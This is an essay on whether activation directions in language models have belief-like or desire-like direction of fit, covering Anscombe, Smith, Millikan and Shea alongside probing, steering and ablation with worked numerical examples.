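# Direction of fit applied to activation directions in neural networks

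## Beliefs, desires and vectors inside a network

In philosophy, a mental state's direction of fit is whether the state ought to match the world or the world ought to match the state. Philosophers use the term mainly to tell beliefs from desires. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list and buys what is on it. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists will be the same.

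Suppose the man has butter on his list but comes home with margarine. The mistake is in what he did, whether he wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him, and he corrects it by going back to the shop. Anscombe points out that it would be absurd for him to change "butter" to "margarine" on the list instead. But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man had margarine in his basket, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

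Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, retells the story with a single grocery list, which someone can use either as a shopping list or as an inventory of what is already in the bag. The list's use, rather than its wording, determines its direction of fit and where a mistake has to be corrected. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, uses the philosopher Patrick Butlin's definitions, on which descriptive content concerns how things are and can be true or false, while directive content concerns what is to be done and can be satisfied or unsatisfied.

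On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (episode *Iwan Williams*), the philosopher Iwan Williams gives the example of beer in a fridge. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief on finding the fridge empty, because the mismatch is a fault in the belief. Beliefs therefore have mind-to-world fit, like the inventory. If someone intends to put beer in the fridge and finds it empty, they still have to put some in. Intentions have world-to-mind fit because the world should change to match the intention. A desire for beer in the fridge has the same fit as the intention but is less closely tied to action, since people often want cake and decide against it.

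Moral judgement is harder to classify as belief or desire. Suppose a woman sees a stranger fall in the street, judges that helping is right, and feels moved to help. She may have two states, a belief that helping is right and a desire to do what is right, either of which could exist without the other. Or she may have a single state that is mistaken if helping is not right and unfulfilled if she walks on. Philosophers call a single state with the fit of both belief and desire a besire. They disagree about whether besires exist and about what direction of fit is.

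### Reading and changing activations

The same puzzle has come up, in different words, in research on language models. Most of these models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has one component, attention, that brings in information from earlier tokens, and another, the multilayer perceptron, that works on each token separately. Neither component overwrites the list. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on, so that

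list after the layer = list before it + attention's update + perceptron's update.

This running total is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token for a given input, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several thousand axes. An activation direction is a vector in that space that stays fixed as activations change from token to token. This geometric sense of "direction" is unrelated to the one in "direction of fit", which is about which of two things ought to match the other. A vector therefore does not have mind-to-world fit merely because it points from "false" towards "true".

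One common way to find an activation direction is to subtract averages. Imagine a network whose activations have only three numbers. Researchers run many true statements through it and get an average activation of (4, 1, 3). False statements average (1, 1, −1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1:

v = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) applies this method to real models, without the final rescaling. The study grouped activations at the last token before the model gave its label (such as "valid" or "invalid") by that label, even when it was wrong, so that the groups would reflect how the model classified each input.

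Suppose a new statement now produces the activation x = (3, 1, 2). Its coordinate along v, meaning how far it extends in that direction, is the projection

v · x = (0.6 × 3) + (0 × 1) + (0.8 × 2) = 3.4.

The average true statement has a coordinate of 4.8 and the average false one −0.2, so 3.4 is on the "true" side of the midpoint, 2.3, and a researcher would guess that the network is treating the statement as true. A probe does much the same with a vector learned from examples. It computes a score w · x + b, and training adjusts the vector w and the constant b until the score predicts the property of interest. Subtracting b from the score and dividing by the length of w gives the coordinate of x along w. The coordinate is more informative when a single direction captures the property well. *Residual Stream & Directions*, a set of notes on the subject, describes the idea that a feature is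 a direction as a common approximation.

Steering changes the activation instead of measuring it. Adding 2v to x gives

(3, 1, 2) + (1.2, 0, 1.6) = (4.2, 1, 3.6),

and the coordinate rises from 3.4 to 5.4. The later layers then run on the altered numbers, and the researcher looks at what the model does differently. Ablation removes the direction altogether. Subtracting 3.4v leaves (0.96, 1, −0.72), whose coordinate along v is zero, while everything at right angles to v stays as it was. Researchers ablate other internal features in the same spirit. In *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, some models had features that stood for a word still to come, such as "accountant", and that caused them to write "an" and not "a" beforehand. When the researchers ablated such features, the output changed.

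Braun (2026) found that steering is effective on average, but that the size of the effect varies from input to input and many behaviours respond unreliably. Steering worked better when the pairs of examples used to build the vector all showed a similar difference, and when the two classes were well separated along the vector.

Being able to read a property from a network's activations does not guarantee being able to steer the network's behaviour with it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied an agent that had to find its way across a grid. The agent's activations held information about its own location and the goal's, but simple activation patching, in which researchers replace activations from one run with activations from another, did not reliably change what it did. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the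 opposite case, in which vectors could steer a model even though the logit lens, a method that converts intermediate activations straight into predicted words, did not reveal the answer in them. Reading and steering are therefore separate tests, and the vector that reads a property best may not be the one that changes behaviour most.

### The question

Some vectors pass both tests. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks a model would choose, then changed the model's choices by steering with the probe's vector. Such a vector could be described as one thing with both fits, in which case it would resemble a besire. A researcher can read it like an inventory of how the model rates its options, and can also write on it like a shopping list that the model then acts on.

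Reading and steering are things researchers do to a network, whereas direction of fit concerns the role a state has for the system it belongs to. Anscombe's shopping list and detective's record show how both methods can fail to reveal that role. A detective who sees the list in advance can use it to predict what the shopper will buy, perhaps very accurately, but it is still a shopping list. Similarly, if the shop orders new stock based on the detective's record, adding butter to the record will cause more butter to arrive on the shelves, but the document is still a record, and the addition makes it false.

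Beliefs often steer behavior, but they are still judged by whether they match the world. Millikan's example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet, which helps its owner stay dry only if there is an umbrella there. If someone could plant that belief in another person on a wet day, it would change where that person walked, and it would still be false if the closet were empty.

Language models provide a similar case. In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Williams and Bayne discuss experiments in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found activation directions that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting activations along these directions caused the models to treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne take this as evidence for states that are at least somewhat belief-like. The steering result is part of that evidence because a state that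 carried information the network never used would be a poor candidate for a belief. Successful steering therefore counts in favour of mind-to-world fit in this case. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues go further and argue that steering in general changes a model's behaviour by changing its beliefs. Even if that is true only of some vectors, a change in behaviour under steering cannot by itself establish that a vector has the direction of fit of a desire.

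Suppose an activation's coordinate along some direction predicts a property of the input or of the model's behaviour, and adding multiples of that direction to the activation changes what the model does. When an activation has a particular coordinate along that direction, is the network in a state that ought to match the world, a state that the world ought to match, both, or neither?

A coordinate might have neither descriptive nor directive content, and affect behaviour only in the way that opening a tap affects the flow of water. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal states with truth conditions. Those states would then have descriptive content, and it would remain open whether any of them also has directive content. On the account in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the content of a state depends on both what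 produces it and what the system is set up to do with it. If direction of fit depends on use in the same way, the relevant facts about the network are what sets the coordinate, what the later layers do with it, and what, if anything, gets corrected when the coordinate and the world don't match.

### Vectors that already have a fit in print

At least one publication explicitly assigns a direction of fit to activation vectors, in this case function vectors. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted these vectors from a small set of attention heads. Each one represents a task, such as translating from English to Spanish, naming a country's capital or finding the opposite of a word. Williams and Bayne write that function vectors "appear to have a *world-to-mind* direction of fit" because intervening on one can start or interrupt its task across a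 wide range of texts, so the vector seems to play part of the action-guiding role of an intention.

This is a brief, hedged remark in a paper about whether chatbots can make assertions, and the argument for it is incomplete. The same paper treats truth directions as belief-like, but steering with those also changes what a model does, so causal influence on the output cannot distinguish the two cases. The most plausible difference is that a function vector represents something to be done and a truth direction represents something being so. This is reasonable, but a network could also represent that the current text is a translation exercise, which is a description, and translate because of it.

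Williams has since examined the question at length in a paper on intention-like representations. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, the paper compares two classes of representation in language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. It finds that the representations are like intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ones. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode, Williams names function vectors as the first candidate and directive function as the first of the five properties, and he explains directive function using direction of fit.

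Gilg and colleagues draw a different contrast, between evaluative representations, which might represent an ice cream as good, and descriptive ones, which might represent it as cold. This contrast does not settle a representation's direction of fit, because a person can believe that something is good as well as want it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, come closer to direction of fit when they distinguish believing that a house is on fire from intending to set it on fire. They regard whether and how networks realise that distinction as an important and under-investigated question. Millikan and Ward allow that a single state can have both descriptive and directive content, but nobody appears to have claimed in print that an activation vector has both directions of fit.

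## What direction of fit means on the rival accounts

Whether a vector has one direction of fit, both or neither depends on what having a direction of fit requires. Philosophers have explained the idea in three main ways. Normative accounts define it by whether the state or the world ought to have been different when the two don't match. Dispositional accounts define it by what a state tends to do when its owner gets evidence against it. Functional accounts define it by what a state is for in the system that uses it. The accounts mostly agree about ordinary cases, such as the beer in the fridge, but a researcher would have to look for something quite different in a network depending on which account they adopted.

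### Which side is at fault

Anscombe asked where the mistake lies when a shopping list and a basket don't match, and defenders of normative accounts ask the same about states of mind. Mark Platts gave a rough statement of the view in *Ways of Meaning* (1979): when a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, whereas "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires". Sobel and Copp (2001) quote this formulation in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* and note that Platts did not endorse it. On the normative account, as Lauria and Deonna (2017) explain in *The Nature of Desire*, it would be wrong to change a desire simply because it is frustrated, and on the usual reading the person who has it should act to satisfy it.

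This view has the advantage of allowing for people who don't do as they should. A man who goes on believing that it will stay dry while black clouds roll in still has a belief, which is why others can criticise him for keeping it.

The qualifier "crudely" is needed because some people want to do terrible things, and it is hard to see in what sense the world should change to suit them. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, considers the kinds of "should" a defender might mean. A moral "should" fails because of these terrible desires. One based on usefulness fails because a false belief can be comforting, or even help someone survive, and still be mistaken. One based on reasons would need a prior account of how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, a difference that a theory of direction of fit was supposed to help explain. Frost thinks the best remaining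 candidate is a bare standard of correctness, by which a false belief is incorrect in itself, while a false sentence on a page is merely false. A pianist breaks a standard of this kind by rearranging the notes of Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata. Gideon Rosen, whose example this is, doubts that such standards are norms at all, since a pianist may have a good reason to play the piece incorrectly, for instance to make someone laugh. Frost calls them a limiting case of a norm.

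Sobel and Copp have a more basic complaint. They agree that different norms apply to beliefs and desires, but think this is because beliefs and desires are already different kinds of state. If beliefs should track the world and desires need not, some non-normative difference between the two must explain why, just as something about the killings that count as murders explains why they are wrong. It doesn't help to say that beliefs ought to be true whereas desires can only be satisfied, since the difference between truth and satisfaction is what needed explaining.

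Some things are what they are because of rules. A chess bishop is whatever piece may move only along diagonals, so even a bottle top can serve as one. A defender of the normative account can say that a belief is likewise a belief because of the rules that apply to it. The defender would still have to explain where those rules come from, since people never agreed on them as they did on the rules of chess.

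In *Changing direction on direction of fit*, Gregory (2012) defends a normative account, on which beliefs and desires differ in the normative relations they stand in. In a later chapter, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, he argues that desires are a kind of belief about what one has reason to do, and that this is consistent with the difference in fit. If this is right, a state that describes an action as worth doing could still be a desire.

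### What happens when the evidence goes the other way

Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with claims about cause and effect, first in a 1987 article and then in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His definition, which he says is rough, compares how two states respond to "a perception with the content that not p":

- a belief that p tends to disappear when its owner has such a perception;
- a desire that p tends to survive it, and disposes its owner to bring it about that p.

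Smith used this contrast to argue that no single state could have both directions of fit. The definition doesn't use the word "should", and it seems to handle the fridge example correctly, since people who see empty shelves tend to lose the belief and, if they have the desire, tend to go to the shop.

Sobel and Copp explain why the awkward phrase "a perception with the content that not p" is needed. Someone who perceives that the road is wet already believes that it is wet, so a definition of belief that mentioned perceiving *that* not-p would be circular. A perception with a certain content need not bring belief with it. A driver on a hot day, for example, sees what look like puddles ahead and knows that they are an illusion. But because the perception doesn't make the driver believe that the road is wet, it also doesn't weaken the belief that the road is dry, which Sobel and Copp say an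 experienced driver has no tendency to give up.

They add several people who don't fit the definition. Fred sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains sure that it will not rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and would not let any appearance change his mind. It would be absurd to conclude that Fred and Jim have no beliefs about these things and merely wish they were so. Sue says she roots for the 49ers, but she switches teams whenever hers starts losing. Her desire that they win vanishes when she sees them lose, as a belief is supposed to, though while it lasts she really does want them to win. In Frost's simpler example, someone who wants a car to be red right now, and sees that it isn't, tends to drop the desire because it is too late to do anything about it.

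Smith can reply that he was describing tendencies, which have exceptions. A glass wrapped in foam still has a tendency to break when dropped. This reply works quite well for Fred, who would presumably lose his belief within an hour in a downpour. It doesn't help much with Jim or Sue, whose desires regularly do the opposite of what the definition predicts. Smith also suggests that people can show a desire by being willing to buy tickets in a lottery for the thing they want. Sobel and Copp answer that Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, which no lottery could award her.

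Their main argument is a dilemma about the state that is supposed to drive out a belief that p. If that state is a belief that not-p, the definition is circular. If it is a mere appearance, people can dismiss it, as the driver dismisses the apparent puddles. Requiring the person to count the appearance as evidence against p makes the definition circular again, because counting something as evidence involves believing something about it. If the state is left unspecified, desires and intentions also meet the definition of belief. A new desire not to visit Paris can drive out an intention to go, and settled contentment with never having seen Paris can drive out the desire to see it. Some normative accounts face the same problem. Nick Zangwill defines a belief that p partly as a state that a perceptual experience that p would make rational, but the driver's experience of puddles doesn't make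 it rational to believe in them.

The circularity would matter less if belief and desire could be defined together. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a definition by Robert Stalnaker, on which to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs, "whatever they are", were true. This defines desire by its connection to belief and action and doesn't require the desire to last, so Sue is no longer a counterexample. According to Frost, Smith says in a footnote that he has whole packages of dispositions in mind. Sobel and Copp don't object to this kind of functionalism, but they think that once the package includes everything it needs, direction of fit is no longer what distinguishes beliefs from desires.

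Lloyd Humberstone (1992) took a different route and located direction of fit in a person's background intentions. Writing B for "believes", W for "wants" and a stroke for "given that", his two conditions are:

belief: Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)

desire: Intend(p / Wp)

Someone who believes p intends not to believe it if it is false, and someone who wants p intends that p be the case, given that they want it. Fred is now easy to classify, because he intends to avoid false beliefs and doesn't think this is one. Sue's fading desire is no problem either, since her intention is conditional on the want and lapses with it. But it is odd to say that she intends a result she can't control.

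Frost objects that people can be alienated from their desires. Someone who has given up smoking may want a cigarette but have no intention of getting one. Humberstone concedes that "intend" is not quite the right word, but according to Frost he never supplies a better one. Humberstone's account is also circular, because it explains both directions of fit in terms of intention, which itself has world-to-mind fit. He knew this and thought some circular explanations were acceptable. Even so, the account would require believers to have intentions about their own beliefs, which infants and most animals presumably lack.

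### Whether the two fits are versions of one thing

Frost concludes that the whole idea is hopeless, a doubt that he developed further in a 2014 article. The talk of two directions suggests a single relation with its terms swapped:

belief: ought-to-fit(mind, world)

desire: ought-to-fit(world, mind)

If this were right, it would explain why there are exactly two fits. But Frost argues that the two sides differ in more than their order. Every belief is true or false, so the standard for belief always has something to apply to, whereas the standard for intention may not. In Anscombe's example, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so no purchase can be at fault for failing to match his intention. The two kinds of state may also differ in form, since people believe *that* something is so but intend *to do* something. A theorist can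 remove this difference by treating intentions as attitudes to propositions, like beliefs, but then has to explain why nobody can intend that 2 + 2 = 4. Any restriction on what people can intend brings the asymmetry back, but without one the account loses its connection with action.

Frost reads Anscombe as comparing a mistake in judgement, which is in a belief, with a mistake in performance, which is in what someone does. On this reading, she never meant to compare two kinds of mental state.

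This is a good argument against assuming that a state must have exactly one direction of fit. It is a much weaker objection to asking separately whether a state can be mistaken about how things are and whether things can fail to be as the state requires. The two answers may have little to do with each other. Failing every test for mind-to-world fit would not give a vector world-to-mind fit, and evidence for one would not count against the other.

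### What a signal is for

Functional accounts begin with much simpler creatures, such as honeybees. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a dance that varies with the nectar's location, and other bees then fly there. Millikan calls the mechanisms in the dancing bee the signal's producer and those in the watching bees its consumer. Each has a proper function, which is roughly what earlier things of its type did that explains why such things continue to be produced. A mechanism need not perform its proper function most of the time. The eyeblink reflex, for example, may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

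Millikan calls a representation directive when it has the proper function of guiding its consumers to bring about a certain condition. A honeybee's dance has the function of getting the watching bees to fly to a particular place, so its directive content is that they should go there. Descriptive content depends on what else has to be true for the consumers to succeed in the normal way. Flying to that place serves the bees' purposes only if there is nectar there, so the descriptive content is that there is nectar there. If the watching bees ignore a correct dance, its directive content is unsatisfied but its descriptive content is still true. If they follow a dance to a meadow with no nectar, its directive content is satisfied but its descriptive content is false.

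Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, reaches the same verdict about the dance without requiring a separate producer and consumer, which makes his account easier to apply to the inside of a complicated system. He begins with a system's task functions, which are outcomes that it produces robustly and that evolution, learning or their contribution to survival has stabilised. Suppose that R is some internal component and C is a condition that R correlates with. Slightly simplified, Shea's definitions are:

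- R has the directive content *produce C* if R's producing C is part of an unmediated explanation of how the system performs its task functions.
- R has the descriptive content *C obtains* if C's obtaining when R occurs is part of such an explanation, and the explanation does not go via R's producing C.

An explanation is unmediated when the correlation with C itself does the explaining, rather than merely accompanying another correlation that does. Without the last clause of the second definition, every directive would also count as a description of its own fulfilment. For example, when an instruction to get sugar works, the animal gets sugar, which helps explain why animals still have the instruction. The dance has descriptive content even with the clause, because dancing doesn't cause nectar to be in the meadow.

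Shea thinks that whether a state is descriptive or directive depends on the point of having it. A descriptive state has a point because C obtains, or probably will by the time the system acts, whereas a purely directive state would have no point if C obtained already. Shea thinks that calling states descriptive when inputs cause them and directive when they cause outputs often gives the right answer, but is wrong as a definition. For example, some cells in a frog's eye could represent flies even if patches of light that attract flies set them off before any fly arrived. Reading a vector and steering with it reveal causes and correlations, which on Shea's account are only the raw material for an explanation.

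Marc Artiga objects that Millikan's account gives directive content to every representation. Even a belief has to prompt some behaviour, so it could count as an instruction to do one of a very long list of things. Shea answers that such a list explains almost nothing about why the system succeeds, and that Millikan can give much the same answer because she relies on the most immediate explanation of what the consumer does. I see no similar reply for a state with few typical effects, so the objection may be correct in that case.

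*Directive Content* (Butlin 2021) raises a related problem that is harder to dismiss, which is what determines whether a representation instructs its consumer to perform an action or describes the action as having a certain value. The bees' dance might mean "fly there", or it might mean that flying there is worthwhile, and the watching bees would leave the hive either way. Butlin contrasts a Liberal View of directive content, which might seem the default, with a Strict View, and argues that there is much to be said for the Strict View. If producing the flight is enough for directive content, the dance has it. Shea discusses two stricter conditions from the literature. Carolyn Price requires a directive state to have the function of producing its outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances, so the dance would qualify only if the bees adapt how they get to the nectar. Imogen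 Dickie requires the system to detect when the outcome has come about and then stop, so the bees would have to register their arrival. Shea rejects both conditions as too demanding, because many simple states that clearly exist to produce something would then lack directive content.

Psychologists and philosophers ask Butlin's question about pleasure and pain. The philosopher Peter Carruthers considers whether a pleasant feeling is an instruction ("more of this!") or represents something as good for the organism, and he prefers the second view. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he concludes that desires have correctness conditions, as beliefs do, and that philosophers are wrong to give them world-to-mind fit. Most philosophers would not go that far. But if philosophers can dispute this about human pleasure, a vector that predicts a model's choices could easily be a description of value, an instruction,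 or both.

### What each account needs from a network

On a normative account, a network needs a standard of error. Suppose an agent built on a language model is working in a folder, and a high coordinate along some direction is supposed to mean that the folder contains a summary file. The coordinate is high, but there is no such file. A researcher can measure both facts, but they are the same whether the network has misdescribed the folder or has not yet carried out an instruction to write a summary. An experiment can show whether the coordinate or the folder changes next, but not which of them ought to have changed. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats the possibility of error as essential to representation, and describes how a system's history can supply the missing standard.

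Smith's account is much easier to test, since it needs only a state that functions as a perception that not-p. The researcher could let the agent list the contents of the folder and see that the file is missing. A left-to-right transformer does not revise its activations at earlier tokens, so the researcher would check whether the coordinate is lower at later ones. If it falls, it is behaving like a belief that the file exists, but if it stays high and the agent writes the file, it is behaving like a desire.

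Sobel and Copp's dilemma also applies here, because the agent might treat the listing as out of date. But their charge of circularity concerns definitions, and a researcher running a test can take some things for granted. The researcher could reasonably vary how reliable the listing appears and check whether the coordinate responds more to listings that the agent also relies on in other ways. Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian model is somewhat encouraging because it predicts behaviour from both the amount of context and the strength of steering. However, it fits averages better than individual responses, and it doesn't predict whether a particular coordinate persists despite contrary evidence.

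Stalnaker's definition can also be tested by experiment, but it is about the dispositions of a whole agent, so an agent could satisfy it without any one vector inside it being the desire. *AI Wellbeing* finds that language agents, which use language models to choose actions, can have beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers. Humberstone's version is of little use as a test, because a researcher would first have to find an intention in the network, which already requires a way of recognising world-to-mind fit.

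A functional account needs a consumer with a function. Researchers can look for the consumer by changing the coordinate and seeing which later components respond. They can also raise the coordinate when there is no summary file and see whether and how the agent's work suffers. If the agent tries to open the missing file and fails, its success seems to depend on the file already existing. If it writes the file and carries on, the coordinate seems to contribute by getting the file written.

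Components can respond in a certain way without having the *function* of responding that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that the norms in such theories are descriptive. Saying that a heart has the function of pumping blood allows for hearts that malfunction, but doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. On the most popular version, a thing's function depends on its history of selection. That gives Sobel and Copp the non-normative difference they asked for, but it also means that two networks with identical weights could differ in their components' functions, and no experiment on the finished networks would reveal the difference. Researchers can examine copies saved during training to see whether a component's response to the coordinate appeared because it improved performance, but they would still need an argument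 that training is the kind of history that gives a component a function.

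## What in a network could have a fit

The accounts of direction of fit are about states, such as a belief that there is beer in the fridge. Researchers who study language models mostly name vectors, such as a truth direction or a refusal direction, and it is not obvious that a vector is a state. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean something inside the network, such as a neuron or an activation direction, or what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content.

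Only something with content could be mistaken or unfulfilled, so the first step is to identify what in the network could carry that content. There are at least four candidates: the vector, a single input's coordinate along it, the whole activation, and the mechanism that sets the coordinate and responds to it.

### Scales and readings

The vector v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the earlier example is the same when the network processes "Paris is in France" and when it processes "Paris is in Spain", so it can't match the facts in one case and fail to match them in the other. It is like the scale on a thermometer, which can't be right or wrong about the temperature of a room the way a reading of 18 can.

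A thermometer's scale can be wrong in a sense, since a manufacturer might print the marks five degrees too high. But the marks are wrong only because they lead to wrong readings, and they might be fine beside a different tube. Similarly, a truth direction that a researcher calculates from badly chosen statements is a poor guide to what the network represents, but the mistake is the researcher's.

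A thermostat's dial can have the same numbers as a thermometer, but turning the dial to 20 sets a target for the room instead of reporting its temperature. The difference is in how the numbers are used, as with Millikan's grocery list. A vector's direction of fit also depends on its use, so nobody could find it by studying the vector alone.

The coordinate is a better candidate because it varies with the input, but a coordinate of 3.4 is not true or false unless it is about something in particular. At the end of "Paris is in Spain", it might mean that the network is treating that statement as true. At the end of another statement, the same number would be about that statement instead. Similarly, if someone carries a thermometer from the kitchen to the garden and it still reads 18, the reading is now right or wrong about the garden. Williams and colleagues, following David Chalmers, distinguish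 representations of objects or properties from representations of whole facts, and they regard it as an open question how models build the second kind from the first. A coordinate along a truth direction seems to contribute only the property of being true, so something else in the network has to contribute the statement.

The whole activation might do that, because it also carries information about the statement, but it carries much more as well. In the example of the agent working in a folder, one activation could include both the information that the summary file is missing and an instruction to write it. The activation would then have no single direction of fit, much like a desk with an inventory and a shopping list on it.

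The last candidate is the mechanism, the weights that cause some components to set the coordinate and others to respond to it. Unlike the coordinate, the mechanism is always present. It can work well or badly, but it can't be false, just as a broken thermometer is faulty but only its reading is false. On a functional account, though, the mechanism gives the coordinate its direction of fit.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four easily confused questions about an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's tasks, whether it is in a format that other parts of the system could use, and whether they do use it. A successful linear probe shows that the information is there in a format simple enough for a linear reader. Whether a format is usable depends on the reader. The retina's output, for example, carries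 information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process it much further before a simple reader could extract it. Similarly, an encrypted file is useful only to someone with the key. Even information in an ideal format may have no effect on anything else in the system.

Baker and colleagues also describe errors in how a state is used, which are easy to overlook if one considers only the state and the world. People who put on prism glasses, which shift what they see, at first reach to one side of an object. Their visual system still has fairly good information about where the object is, but that information leads to the wrong hand movement. A network could make the same kind of error. If an agent has an accurate coordinate for "the file is missing" but still tries to open the file, its use of the coordinate needs correcting, not the coordinate or the folder.

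Saying that an activation direction has mind-to-world fit is shorthand for saying that, in some range of contexts, parts of the network set and respond to the coordinate along that direction so that a particular value puts the network in a state that ought to match the world. With world-to-mind fit, the value puts the network in a state that the world ought to match. Both claims are generalisations, and either could hold at one layer and fail at another, or hold only at tokens that end a statement.

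This allows a direction to have both fits in a rather weak sense. Its coordinates might be readings on some occasions and settings on others, just as the same scale can be printed on both thermometers and thermostats. A besire would require more, since a single coordinate would have to be both a reading and a setting at once.

### Probes and displacements

When researchers steer with a probe's vector, they use the same list of numbers both to read an activation and to change it. A shopping example shows how these uses differ. A basket of 12 eggs and 2 loaves can be written as (12, 2), and prices of £0.25 an egg and £1.50 a loaf as (0.25, 1.50). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the cost, £6. Both lists are pairs of numbers, but adding the prices to the basket would make no sense. The two also change in opposite ways when the units change. If the shop counts eggs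 in dozens, the basket becomes (1, 2) and the price list becomes (3, 1.50), while the cost is still £6.

A steering vector is a displacement, an amount to add to an activation, and is like a basket. A probe is a rule for getting a number out of an activation, and is like a price list. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make this precise. Suppose that an invertible matrix A rewrites every activation h as Ah. Then

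displacement: v becomes Av

probe: w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw

and the probe's score, w · h, stays the same. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no linear rule for turning probes into displacements is consistent under all such rewritings, except the useless one that turns every probe into zero. An inner product, which is a formula for lengths and angles, does supply a rule, but the rule is consistent only under rewritings that preserve those lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one inner product among many. A researcher who adds a probe's weights to an activation is relying on it, usually without mentioning it.

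A network with two numbers in each activation is enough to show how this can go wrong. Let

h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1) = (s + n, n).

Here s is the signal, say 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n is noise, which varies from statement to statement but has the same average for both groups. The probe w = (1, −1) reads the signal perfectly, because

w · h = (s + n) − n = s.

The second number in the activation contains no signal. Its weight of −1 in the probe only cancels the noise in the first number. The average activations for true and false statements differ by (1, 0). The angle between (1, −1) and (1, 0) is 45 degrees, with a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

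Suppose a later layer reads only the second number. Adding the mean difference (1, 0) changes only the first number, so what the later layer reads stays the same. Adding the probe's vector, scaled to length 1, adds (0.71, −0.71), which lowers what the later layer reads by 0.71.

The null result is correct here, because the later layer doesn't use the signal. But steering with the probe's vector would still change the network's behaviour, because it would interfere with the noise. The vector would pass the reading test and the steering test for unrelated reasons, and a researcher who saw both results would naturally but wrongly conclude that the network had been using the signal.

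Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the probe's direction from h leaves

(n + s/2, n + s/2).

Before ablation, the later layer read n, which had the same average for true and false statements. It now reads n + s/2, whose average differs between them. Ablation was meant to remove the signal, but it has added half of it to the only component the later layer reads. Ablation uses the vector twice, first to measure how much to remove and then as the direction in which to remove it, so it also depends on the dot product. Subtracting s(1, 0) instead would remove the signal without changing what the later layer reads.

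Steering with a probe's vector can still give the right answer. If the later layer reads the first number instead, the mean difference raises that number by 1 and the probe's vector raises it by 0.71, and both results correctly show that the signal matters. But the result depends on facts about the noise that the researcher may not have checked.

It can even depend on how the network stores its numbers. Suppose the first number is stored at half its size and later weights are doubled to compensate. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the mean difference is now (0.5, 0), the probe is (2, −1), and the cosine between them has risen to 0.89. Adding the unit probe vector now lowers what the later layer reads by 0.45 instead of 0.71. Yao and colleagues show that such changes are possible inside attention, in the query and key vectors that determine which earlier tokens a token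 draws on, so what the network computes does not determine the angles between those vectors. These changes leave the residual stream as it was, so they are no reason to distrust angles there, where most steering takes place.

Yao and colleagues find two different uses of one vector in a well-known study of refusal by Andy Arditi and colleagues. Arditi and colleagues added a mean difference to activations, which makes its length matter, and separately removed the corresponding direction, which makes its length irrelevant. Both interventions worked, and they counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't dispute either result, but they object that the two operations concern different mathematical objects, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

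### Converting one into the other

Neuroscientists who decode brain activity have faced the same problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) discusses when a decoder's weights can be interpreted in terms of the brain processes under study. It gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove tissue. A decoder's weights form a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements and may put a large weight on a sensor that picks up only noise. The surgeon needs something closer to a pattern, which describes how the signal shows up in each sensor. In the two-number network, (1, −1) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern.

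A filter can be converted into a pattern using the covariance of the data, which records how the measurements vary together. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this conversion to recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. For a single signal it is

pattern = (covariance of the measurements × filter) / variance of the signal.

If s and n are uncorrelated, putting (1, −1) into this formula gives (1, 0), as it should.

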